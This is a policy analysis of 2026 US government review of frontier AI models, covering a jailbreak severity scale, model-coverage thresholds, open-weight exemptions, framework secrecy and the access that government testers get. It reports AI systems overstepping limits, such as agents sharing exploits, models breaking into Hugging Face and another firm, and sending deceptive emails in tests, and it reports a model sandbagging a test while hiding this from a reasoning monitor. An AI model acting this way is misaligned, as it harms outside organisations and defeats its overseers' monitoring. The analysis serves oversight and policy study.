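- **Early access.** If a model materially advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, selected government partners will get expanded early access to it and to its safeguards. Anthropic's staff will work alongside the testers.
- **Information.** The company will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards so that they can test them. They will also see its threat intelligence reports before publication.
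- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power.
- **Common standards.** It will help the government and other developers write a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic presented these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the shutdown. They also contain no numbers, so officials could not use the announcement to demand 30 days with the next model or any particular amount of computing power.

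Anthropic opened a new programme for security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the programme as unusually open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for findings or cover jailbreaks on other subjects, such as biological weapons.

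### A scale for judging jailbreaks

A source told Axios that the government might never have imposed export controls if there had been a shared way to rate jailbreaks (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and had published an early version by 3 July 2026 (Mitchell, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

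The draft rates each jailbreak on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score four dimensions:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work, or speeds up experts significantly, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
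- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

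The assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. But if the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, regardless of the other dimensions.

A technique can score high on some dimensions and low on others, as two invented cases show. In case A, a specialist spends months getting a model to write an attack on a previously unknown flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. The technique works only on that flaw, and the specialist tells only the developer. In case B, a technique is widely available online, works on the first try and helps with a dozen kinds of attack, but the results are only slightly better than what free tools produce. The scores below assume that each dimension runs from 0 to 4.

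| Dimension | Invented case A: hospital software | Invented case B: public technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 13 |

Case B scores far higher, although most hospital administrators would probably worry more about case A. The draft lets assessors raise a level partly for this reason. Its example is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow. So the assessors could choose to raise case A's level, but the sum alone would not raise it.

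Case B also shows how much the rating depends on the first dimension, capability gain. Suppose that a month later another company releases a free model that can do everything the jailbreak made possible. The capability gain falls from 1 to 0, and a jailbreak with 13 points becomes informational. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

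By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored zero on capability gain and therefore been rated CJS-0. That might not have settled the June dispute, because officials could have chosen a different baseline, such as one that left out Chinese models, or argued that the assessors should test what else the technique could unlock. But the two sides would have been arguing about something they could test, instead of whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

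Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, and none of the draft's four dimensions captures this. It also compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has been used to rate ordinary software flaws for about two decades. The US government recently stopped using CVSS scores to decide how quickly its agencies must fix flaws, partly because the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates.

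CNAS proposed a rival scheme with CAISI and the NSA as assessors. Three of its dimensions resemble Anthropic's: how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or also through a long automated task. Depth seems worth adding because a model that keeps working for hours can do much more damage than one that answers a single question.

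In late November 2026, five months after the dispute, Anthropic still described its framework as an early draft. By early December, there was no sign that Anthropic's partners had finished the framework or that the US government had adopted it.

### The effect on OpenAI

The dispute affected OpenAI before Anthropic had settled it. The day after the shutdown, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready for release. On 26 June it announced that it would preview the model to selected partners approved by the US government and wait some weeks before releasing it more widely. Wingrove and Metz report that it did so at the administration's request.

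OpenAI then had to negotiate without knowing what Anthropic had agreed to. It held daily technical discussions with officials, according to a source cited by Axios, but had no insight into the talks between Anthropic and the White House, which were the only precedent for what would satisfy the government.

On 7 July the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI released it widely on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive" on CNBC and said the company would learn from its first time through it.

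The White House's statement seems inconsistent with what had happened. Officials had approved the preview customers, individually or as a group, and a week earlier Lutnick had written of approving Fable 5. Axios says both companies got "nods from the government" before their wide releases. The White House probably had reasons to avoid the word "approve", since it would have shared the blame if GPT-5.6 caused harm, and it had just issued an order disclaiming any licensing system.

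As far as anyone has disclosed, OpenAI was legally free to release GPT-5.6 in June, but after Anthropic's shutdown it did as officials asked. Lee argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the government's treatment of Anthropic had become a policy for the whole industry. That seems right for those few weeks, when two leading developers did not offer finished models to the public until officials were satisfied.

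### What the parties had to improvise

The talks got both companies' models to the public, but they produced answers for two cases and few rules for the next one. Officials and developers had to improvise on several questions:

- **Who should receive a report of a dangerous jailbreak?** Amazon's warning reached the Treasury because Jassy happened to be on the phone to the White House. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process that receives such reports, reproduces the attack and tries it on other companies' models. In June, Anthropic published the comparison itself.
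- **What evidence should the developer see?** Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said that evening that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to work out for itself which report they were relying on.
- **How long should the developer have?** Ninety minutes is long enough to switch a model off, but nobody can train and test a new classifier in that time.
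- **How good must a fix be?** Officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, although many security experts say that no known method achieves this. They eventually accepted a classifier that stops one technique more than 99% of the time. Whether they would have accepted 95% is anyone's guess.
- **Who decides that the problem is over?** Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office all joined the technical talks, and agency heads came round to the changes gradually. A developer facing the same problem again would not know whose agreement it needed.
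- **Which foreigners may use the strongest models?** The June directive treated a London hospital and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners abroad.

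## Which models should be covered, and where should the threshold lie?

A US official said in June that models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but didn't explain how a developer could tell whether its model had reached that level. The testing agreements don't make this clear either, because they refer to "frontier" or "major new" models and give no figure.

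A government can set the threshold based on the computing power used in training, a score on a fixed test, closeness to the best current models, or a judgement of the harm a model could do. All four methods fail in some cases. The most workable rule is probably to select models for examination using a public measure that is easy to apply, then test them for dangerous abilities to decide which to cover. The United States has chosen a classified test with no public measure.

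### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

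The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The threshold is 10²⁶ in both California and New York, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would therefore cross the EU's threshold but not California's, which is set by SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The previous federal threshold was also 10²⁶, as is the one in a proposed federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

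Choosing between the two figures partly means deciding how early to step in. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) put 10²⁵ at the frontier of the time and 10²⁶ above it. A threshold above the frontier applies only to future models, whose abilities are hard to predict. A threshold at the frontier may come too late, because models there may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious, but it can burden developers whose models pose no unusual risk.

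Legislators favor compute thresholds because a developer knows the figure before training begins and outsiders can estimate it. A company running 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about ten days and 10²⁶ in a little over three months. A government that knew how many chips the company was using, and for how long, could check its claims about compute without seeing the model.

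The weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow end of that range, and in less than seven months at the fast end.

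Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute when the model runs. A model trained with only 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if the smaller model tries many answers or reasons at length and the larger one answers in a single pass. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. It also quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

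Hooker's criticism is convincing if officials use the compute figure alone to decide whether a model is dangerous, but it has less force if they use the figure only to decide which companies to contact. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends compute only as an initial filter of this kind. The filter still needs regular updating, and it will miss a small model that someone has fine-tuned for hacking.

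### A score on a fixed test

A government could instead set the threshold as a score on a test, such as 80% on a set of hacking tasks. This measures ability directly, however the developer achieved it. Anyone with access to both the model and the test can check the result, but before release only the developer and those it chooses have access to the model.

Events in June 2026 showed that a model's benchmark score can have little to do with what officials care about. On CyberGym, which measures whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Any CyberGym threshold that covered Mythos 5 would also have covered OpenAI's model. But OpenAI released its update on 22 June, while export controls kept Mythos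 5 off the market. Neither the White House nor OpenAI explained the difference to Axios. It may have had more to do with the Fable jailbreak and the government's poor relations with Anthropic than with either model's hacking ability.

A threshold based on test scores also becomes outdated. As models improve, more of them reach it, until the rule covers cheap products that nobody worries about. Officials then have to raise the threshold, which means deciding that an ability that alarmed them last year is now acceptable. Sometimes it will be, because defenders have repaired the flaws that such models can find, but officials can't tell from the test score whether that has happened.

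The tasks in a published test can also end up in training data. A model that has seen the answers gets a higher score than its abilities justify, and its developer could face a review because the model had memorized them.

### Closeness to the best current models

The word "frontier" implies a comparison with other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies the term to a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes that definition and gives a similar one of its own, covering models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks. Because these definitions are relative, nobody has to amend a law every time the technology improves.

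The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how such a rule would work. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into this single scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If an agreement covered every model within five points of the leader, the threshold would be 169, and GPT-6 Astra would just be covered.

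Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the frontier gains 5 points in a little over four months. A model at the frontier in November would therefore fall outside the rule in March, although it would be no less dangerous. Progress also comes in jumps, and the release of Fable 5.2 would have raised the floor from 164 to 169 in a day.

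For Fable 5.2 this might not matter much, since officials would have had their chance to test it in November. The bigger problem is a different company's model that reaches 174 for the first time the following April. It would escape review, and its safeguards might be much weaker than Anthropic's. Even if it were no more capable than Fable 5.2, attackers could use it to get help that they can't get from Fable 5.2.

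A wider margin makes the problem less urgent. At Epoch AI's rate, a margin of "no more than a year behind" is about 14 points, which would put the floor at 160 and keep a model like Fable 5.2 in scope until about November 2027. But officials would have many more models to examine.

Relative rules can also be based on compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers thresholds at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude below the largest training run to date. If the largest run took 10²⁷ operations, the middle threshold would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶.

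Anyone can check whether a released model is covered by comparing it with a public index, but the developer of an unreleased model can't be sure it will be covered at launch, because competitors' releases can raise the floor. A developer might set aside 30 days for the review of a model that scores 170, then find in launch week that a rival's release has raised the floor to 172, above the model's score.

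### A judgement of real-world harm

People ultimately want to know how much damage a model would do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes thresholds based on an estimate of this risk from thresholds based on capability or compute.

Suppose a government decides to review any model that would add more than $100 million a year to the damage from cybercrime. Its analysts think that 1,000 criminal groups would try the model, that 2% of them would carry out an attack they couldn't have managed otherwise, and that each attack would cause $10 million in damage. The total is $200 million, so the government reviews the model. If another analyst put the share of groups at 0.5%, the total would be $50 million and the model wouldn't be reviewed, and nobody has good enough data to choose between the two estimates.

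This method can account for who will use a model and what safeguards it has. Officials reasoned this way in June when they allowed known organisations to use Mythos 5 before allowing the public to use Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. A threshold based on compute or a test score would not have distinguished between the two releases, since the underlying model was the same.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can hardly check whether a judgement of harm is sound or reflects a grudge against the company. The original decision to restrict both models was such a judgement, and the government published very little evidence for it.

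De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wants any trigger to serve as an administrative screen. Officials would combine it with tests of dangerous abilities, checks for significant changes after training, and a review of how the developer plans to release the model and how many people it will reach. This seems right. Compute is a weak indicator of danger but easy to check, whereas estimates of harm are very hard to check, so it makes sense to screen models by compute first and estimate harm only for a small number of them.

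### How the United States draws the line

Executive Order 14409 sets no compute threshold. Under the text published in the Federal Register, the NSA director sets the threshold using classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its model's results but has no right to them. The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a particular model has crossed it, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises.

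The framework that officials completed in August seems to define a covered frontier model differently. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, such a model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Axios found no clear definition of the last two criteria, and a source familiar with the briefing told Nolan the same.

Ramkumar's sources for *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) told him that the capabilities in question were in cybersecurity and hacking, and that performance benchmarks would reveal them. They also said that companies and the White House might disagree about what counted as state of the art. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to take part, but Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. SpaceX now includes xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, so the Commerce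 Department could be testing a model that the White House framework does not cover.

The reported definition mixes several of the methods above. "State of the art" is a comparison with other models, "national security risk" is a judgement of harm, and the NSA's threshold is presumably a score on a classified test. If a model has to meet every condition, a closed model that could shut down a power grid would fall outside the framework once enough better models existed. Officials probably didn't intend that, but a developer that wanted to skip the review could argue that its model was exempt.

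In practice, officials seem to use particular models as yardsticks. A White House official told WIRED that the framework would extend to open models once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language account, *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). A named model makes a fairly good threshold because it stays fixed as the frontier moves, and developers can compare their own results with published ones. But somebody still has to decide which benchmark results count. On CyberGym, for example, GPT-5.5-Cyber had already passed Mythos 5 in June.

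In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still listing the framework's coverage among the things that outsiders didn't know.

### Should open-weight models be exempt?

The August framework excludes open-weight models, and Axios reports that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. SmarterX, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that the exemption covers Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, and apparently Chinese open-weight models too.

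One argument for the exemption is that it protects competition. Companies trying to catch up with the leaders often publish their weights, and a wait of up to 30 days would slow them down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Another argument is that open models have mostly been weaker than the best closed ones, so officials would have learned less from reviewing them. That argument no longer holds once an open model catches up, which is also when the White House expects to include open models.

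The framework depends on companies wanting to please the US government, and Chinese developers have little reason to. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios, referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The administration has considered other tools, including making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, and putting the developers on the Entity List, which would bar American access to them without a licence.

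The main argument against the exemption is that releasing weights is irreversible. When officials wanted Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic could switch it off. If Anthropic had published the weights, thousands of people would have had copies, and some would have removed the safeguards. Review before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. The exemption also lets a developer avoid review by publishing the weights of its most dangerous model, which is odd for a security rule, even if few companies would give away such a valuable product for that reason.

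The exemption may not help developers of open models much either. Some of them worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", according to Nolan, and 凤凰网 reports that administration officials share the concern. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the policy could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

The case for exempting American open models from the NSA's threshold is weak. Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting, and the government could ask them for early access just as it asks Anthropic. If their models are below the threshold, the review places no burden on them. Mitchell (2026) reported in August, in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that officials had told industry they were considering including open models.

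The government can't expect early access to Chinese models, but it doesn't need permission to test them after release. Anyone can download the weights on the day they come out, and CAISI's job already includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries. The results would come too late to stop the release, but the government could still use them to warn hospitals and banks about the capabilities attackers had just acquired.

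### Hacking and the other dangers

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and there are practical reasons to start there. The order followed the announcement of Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, and the NSA knows more about hacking than about most other subjects. Hacking is also relatively easy to test, because an attack on a simulated network either works or doesn't. And a few weeks' warning lets defenders repair software before a model comes out, while there is no comparable repair for a population vulnerable to a new virus.

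That last point also counts against a cyber-only threshold. If society can't patch itself against a pathogen, it matters more to know beforehand whether a model can help someone make one. The order's threshold would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which lists chemical, biological and radiological attacks, loss of control over AI systems, and mass job displacement among frontier risks. CAISI's agreements partly fill the gap, since its remit includes biological and chemical weapons, but they cover only the five developers that have signed them and have no published threshold.

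Loss of control fits a cyber threshold even less well, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as on what it can do. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 made the difference clear:

- **OpenAI.** Agents that were testing an unreleased model left one another notes in an internal software repository, which grew into a kind of message board for sharing partial exploits. Two OpenAI models later broke into the AI developer platform Hugging Face. Mitchell cites an analysis by Hugging Face that counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.
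- **UK AISI.** During the institute's own cyber tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards.
- **Meta.** A testing company's configuration error gave Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model broke into another firm's systems and made changes there.

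All these models were good at hacking, so a cyber benchmark would have detected part of the danger. It would not have shown that they would attack real targets nobody had told them to attack. The Meta case is also a problem for the August framework, because Ramkumar's sources thought Meta was one of the companies that might not have to take part.

The incidents also expose a gap in when models are covered. OpenAI's agents caused trouble while running on a model the company had not released, and a review that begins 30 days before release comes too late for such cases. Nolan notes that earlier governance proposals often overlooked companies' internal use of their own models.

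The other gap is that thresholds apply to one model at a time, although much of the risk may come from several models working together. De Mooy argues that reviewers should also look at which models call which others, and what tools and data they can access. This is a fair criticism of every threshold in this section, but it is much harder to turn into a rule because customers can combine models in ways that no developer planned.

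### Should the threshold be secret?

Some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) adds that a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. Publishing the threshold might also give clues about which kinds of attack the NSA considers hard.

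The government has kept much more than the tasks secret. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to make it disclose the framework and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In a refusal dated 30 October, officials withheld every page of the 30 records they had found, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*).

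Most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a "covered model". The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework document. If officials were already using the label then, they were applying it before they had finished writing its definition.

Secrecy on this scale makes it hard for a company to plan for a review. The Next Web points out that mostly big companies saw the framework, while smaller and open-source developers have to guess what is in it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) makes the same point about US allies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen,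 which rarely agree about technology policy.

Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat companies equally. If the NSA covered one company's model but not a rival's similar one, neither Congress nor the public would have anything to check the decision against.

Export controls suggest a way to publish the threshold while keeping the test secret. De Mooy points out that for decades the US government has published technical limits, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified, so a company could read the rule and tell whether it was covered. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a similar point about AI to Mitchell, saying that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

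Publishing the threshold score for a secret test would not be enough, because a developer that has never seen the tasks can't tell whether its model would score above or below 70. The developer needs a written description of the ability being tested, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help, and preferably a public test that gives similar results. The public test would be less accurate than the classified one, so the NSA would still have to decide whether models near the threshold are covered. But a developer whose model is well below the threshold could expect not to be covered, and one whose model is well above it could plan for the review.

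If the threshold is public, companies might try to keep their scores just under it. This would be a serious problem in a compulsory system but is a minor one in a voluntary system, because a developer that wants to avoid the review can decline it.

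## What access do government testers need, and what do they get?

Government testers typically get about a week with an unreleased model, through an interface on which the developer has switched off some safeguards. A week is long enough to find obvious dangers but often too short to design new tests. Testers may also need access to a model's internal workings to answer some questions, such as whether it is deliberately hiding an ability. As of January 2026, developers of closed models had apparently never given outside testers that access.

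### From the public product to the weights

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the calculations behind the answers, and sometimes permission to train the model further. White-box access lets testers inspect all of the model's internals. Deeper access produces more reliable results, but it also lets a careless or dishonest tester leak more information.

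Suppose officials want to know whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network. If they have only the public product, they can find out what an ordinary customer would get. If the model refuses to help, they learn about its safeguards but not whether it could have helped without them. Limits on customer requests may also keep them from making enough attempts to be sure. This kind of testing requires nothing from the developer, but it can happen only after the model is released, when criminals can use it too.

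Officials need access to a model without safeguards to measure what it is able to do. Turning off the classifiers that block dangerous requests isn't always enough, because developers also train their models to refuse them. Some developers supply a "helpful-only" version that never had this training, which testers can compare with the finished product. If the helpful-only version completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the public version completed 3, officials would know that the safeguards were working and that anyone who got past them would gain a great deal of help with hacking. Developers take a considerable risk by sharing this version, because a dishonest tester could use it to attack a real hospital.

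Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read it can often tell whether a model doesn't know how to exploit a flaw or knows how but declines. They can also see when the model suspects a test. Developers usually show customers a summary at most, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. But written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

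Testers who can fine-tune a model on their own examples can remove its remaining refusals and get closer to measuring the most it can do. This matters particularly if customers can also fine-tune or download the model, because attackers could do the same. Grey-box access may also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, testers who ask 1,000 times still have about a 37% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, they could calculate its likelihood directly. But outsiders can also use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. The fine-tuning examples that testers used to defeat the safeguards would also help attackers if they leaked.

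White-box access covers the weights and the signals that pass through the network as it works. Testers can look for internal patterns associated with lying or deliberate underperformance, and can alter the signals to bring out abilities that no request would reveal. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have worked best at uncovering hidden abilities in open models, but they knew of no outside tester who had tried them on a closed one. The risk of theft is a good reason not to hand over the weights, because anyone who has them has the whole product and can remove its safeguards. It is a weaker reason to refuse white-box tests, since the developer can keep the weights on its servers and let testers examine the model through a special interface or at its offices.

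Testers also need documents. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain a refusal, and the company's own test results may show that outsiders have missed something. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but the tester can't check it without seeing those results.

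Charnock and colleagues argue that grey-box access is "clearly within reach" for developers because confidentiality agreements and ordinary security controls would deal with most of the risk. Their case is strong, since developers have already let some outsiders fine-tune models and see log-probabilities.

### What testers have had in practice

Little is public about the access that American government testers get. NIST has said that developers often reduce or remove the safeguards and that the agreements allow classified testing. There, officials can presumably ask a model questions that they could not show to a company, for instance about weapons design. NIST's announcement did not mention visible reasoning, fine-tuning or model internals.

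More is known about tests of the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their classifiers, information about their design and known weaknesses, and the scores the classifiers assign to requests. A tester whose request is blocked can use the scores to see whether rewording it brought it closer to getting through.

Time is scarcer. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had given outside testers more than 20 working days. The longest OpenAI had given any outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

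For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect testing durations from developers' and testers' reports, then spot-checked the results. The table combines some of those figures with OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. It includes three private testers, METR, SecureBio (which studies biological risks) and Apollo Research (which looks for deception by AI models).

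| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

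Developers often don't publish how long testers had access, so these cases may not be typical. But they show how little time some testers have had with very capable models. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. It did test Astra, but warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was so short.

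Testers of the same model can also get quite different access. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of Astra, with OpenAI's classifiers off. Apollo had a near-final version and could read its reasoning for two of the three days. Apollo had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. It also ran out of time for some tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while carrying out tasks.

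Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a similar mixture. Outside testers got versions trained to refuse harmful requests, versions without that training, or both. UK AISI tested the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, its alignment and how easily others could monitor its reasoning. That was broad access for a government body, though the testing time was short.

### Which version should they test, and when?

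A model can keep changing until shortly before launch. Testers often receive a checkpoint, or snapshot, which is a version the developer saved during training. METR, for example, had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5.

Results from a checkpoint may not apply to the finished model. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its biological red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. The company expected the final model's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar but did not compare the two directly. That expectation was reasonable, but a last round of training can make a model more capable or less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and testers who have seen only the checkpoint would not see either change.

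The August framework reportedly asks for near-final models, which avoid this problem but leave developers little time to fix what testers find. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. If testers on that schedule took four days to find a serious jailbreak, the developer would have three days to fix it, and probably nobody outside the company would have time to test the fix.

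It would be better to test twice. Testers could use an early checkpoint for slow work, such as building new tests and looking for jailbreaks, and then repeat the most important tests on the near-final model. METR's schedule for GPT-5 allowed some of this. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. The 30 days in the August framework contain about 21 working days, which is just enough for the minimum in the EU code and leaves almost no time for repairs and a second round.

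A review shortly before release also comes too late to test the model before the developer uses it internally. Anthropic reports "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 in the period before release. A company that started using a model internally on 1 March and released it on 1 June could give officials the full 30 days and still have used it for two months before they saw it. Asking for near-final models makes that delay longer.

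One remedy is to let outsiders examine the company as well as the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have to internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in the developer's offices. The evaluators could find out which agents are running, what those agents can access and whether anyone reads the logs, none of which is visible through an external interface. METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. The early trials were short, involved few evaluators and covered a narrow range of activity. None of the three British memoranda provides for anything similar.

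### Protecting the model and the tests

An unreleased model without safeguards would be valuable to criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services. The August framework reportedly includes secure storage and access logs. Developers could also use precautions that Charnock and colleagues found in industries with outside inspectors, such as giving testers accounts that expire automatically, showing them only the files they need and having them sign nondisclosure agreements. The developer can appoint one person to coordinate the work. Following a common standard for outside evaluations would also save both sides time negotiating terms.

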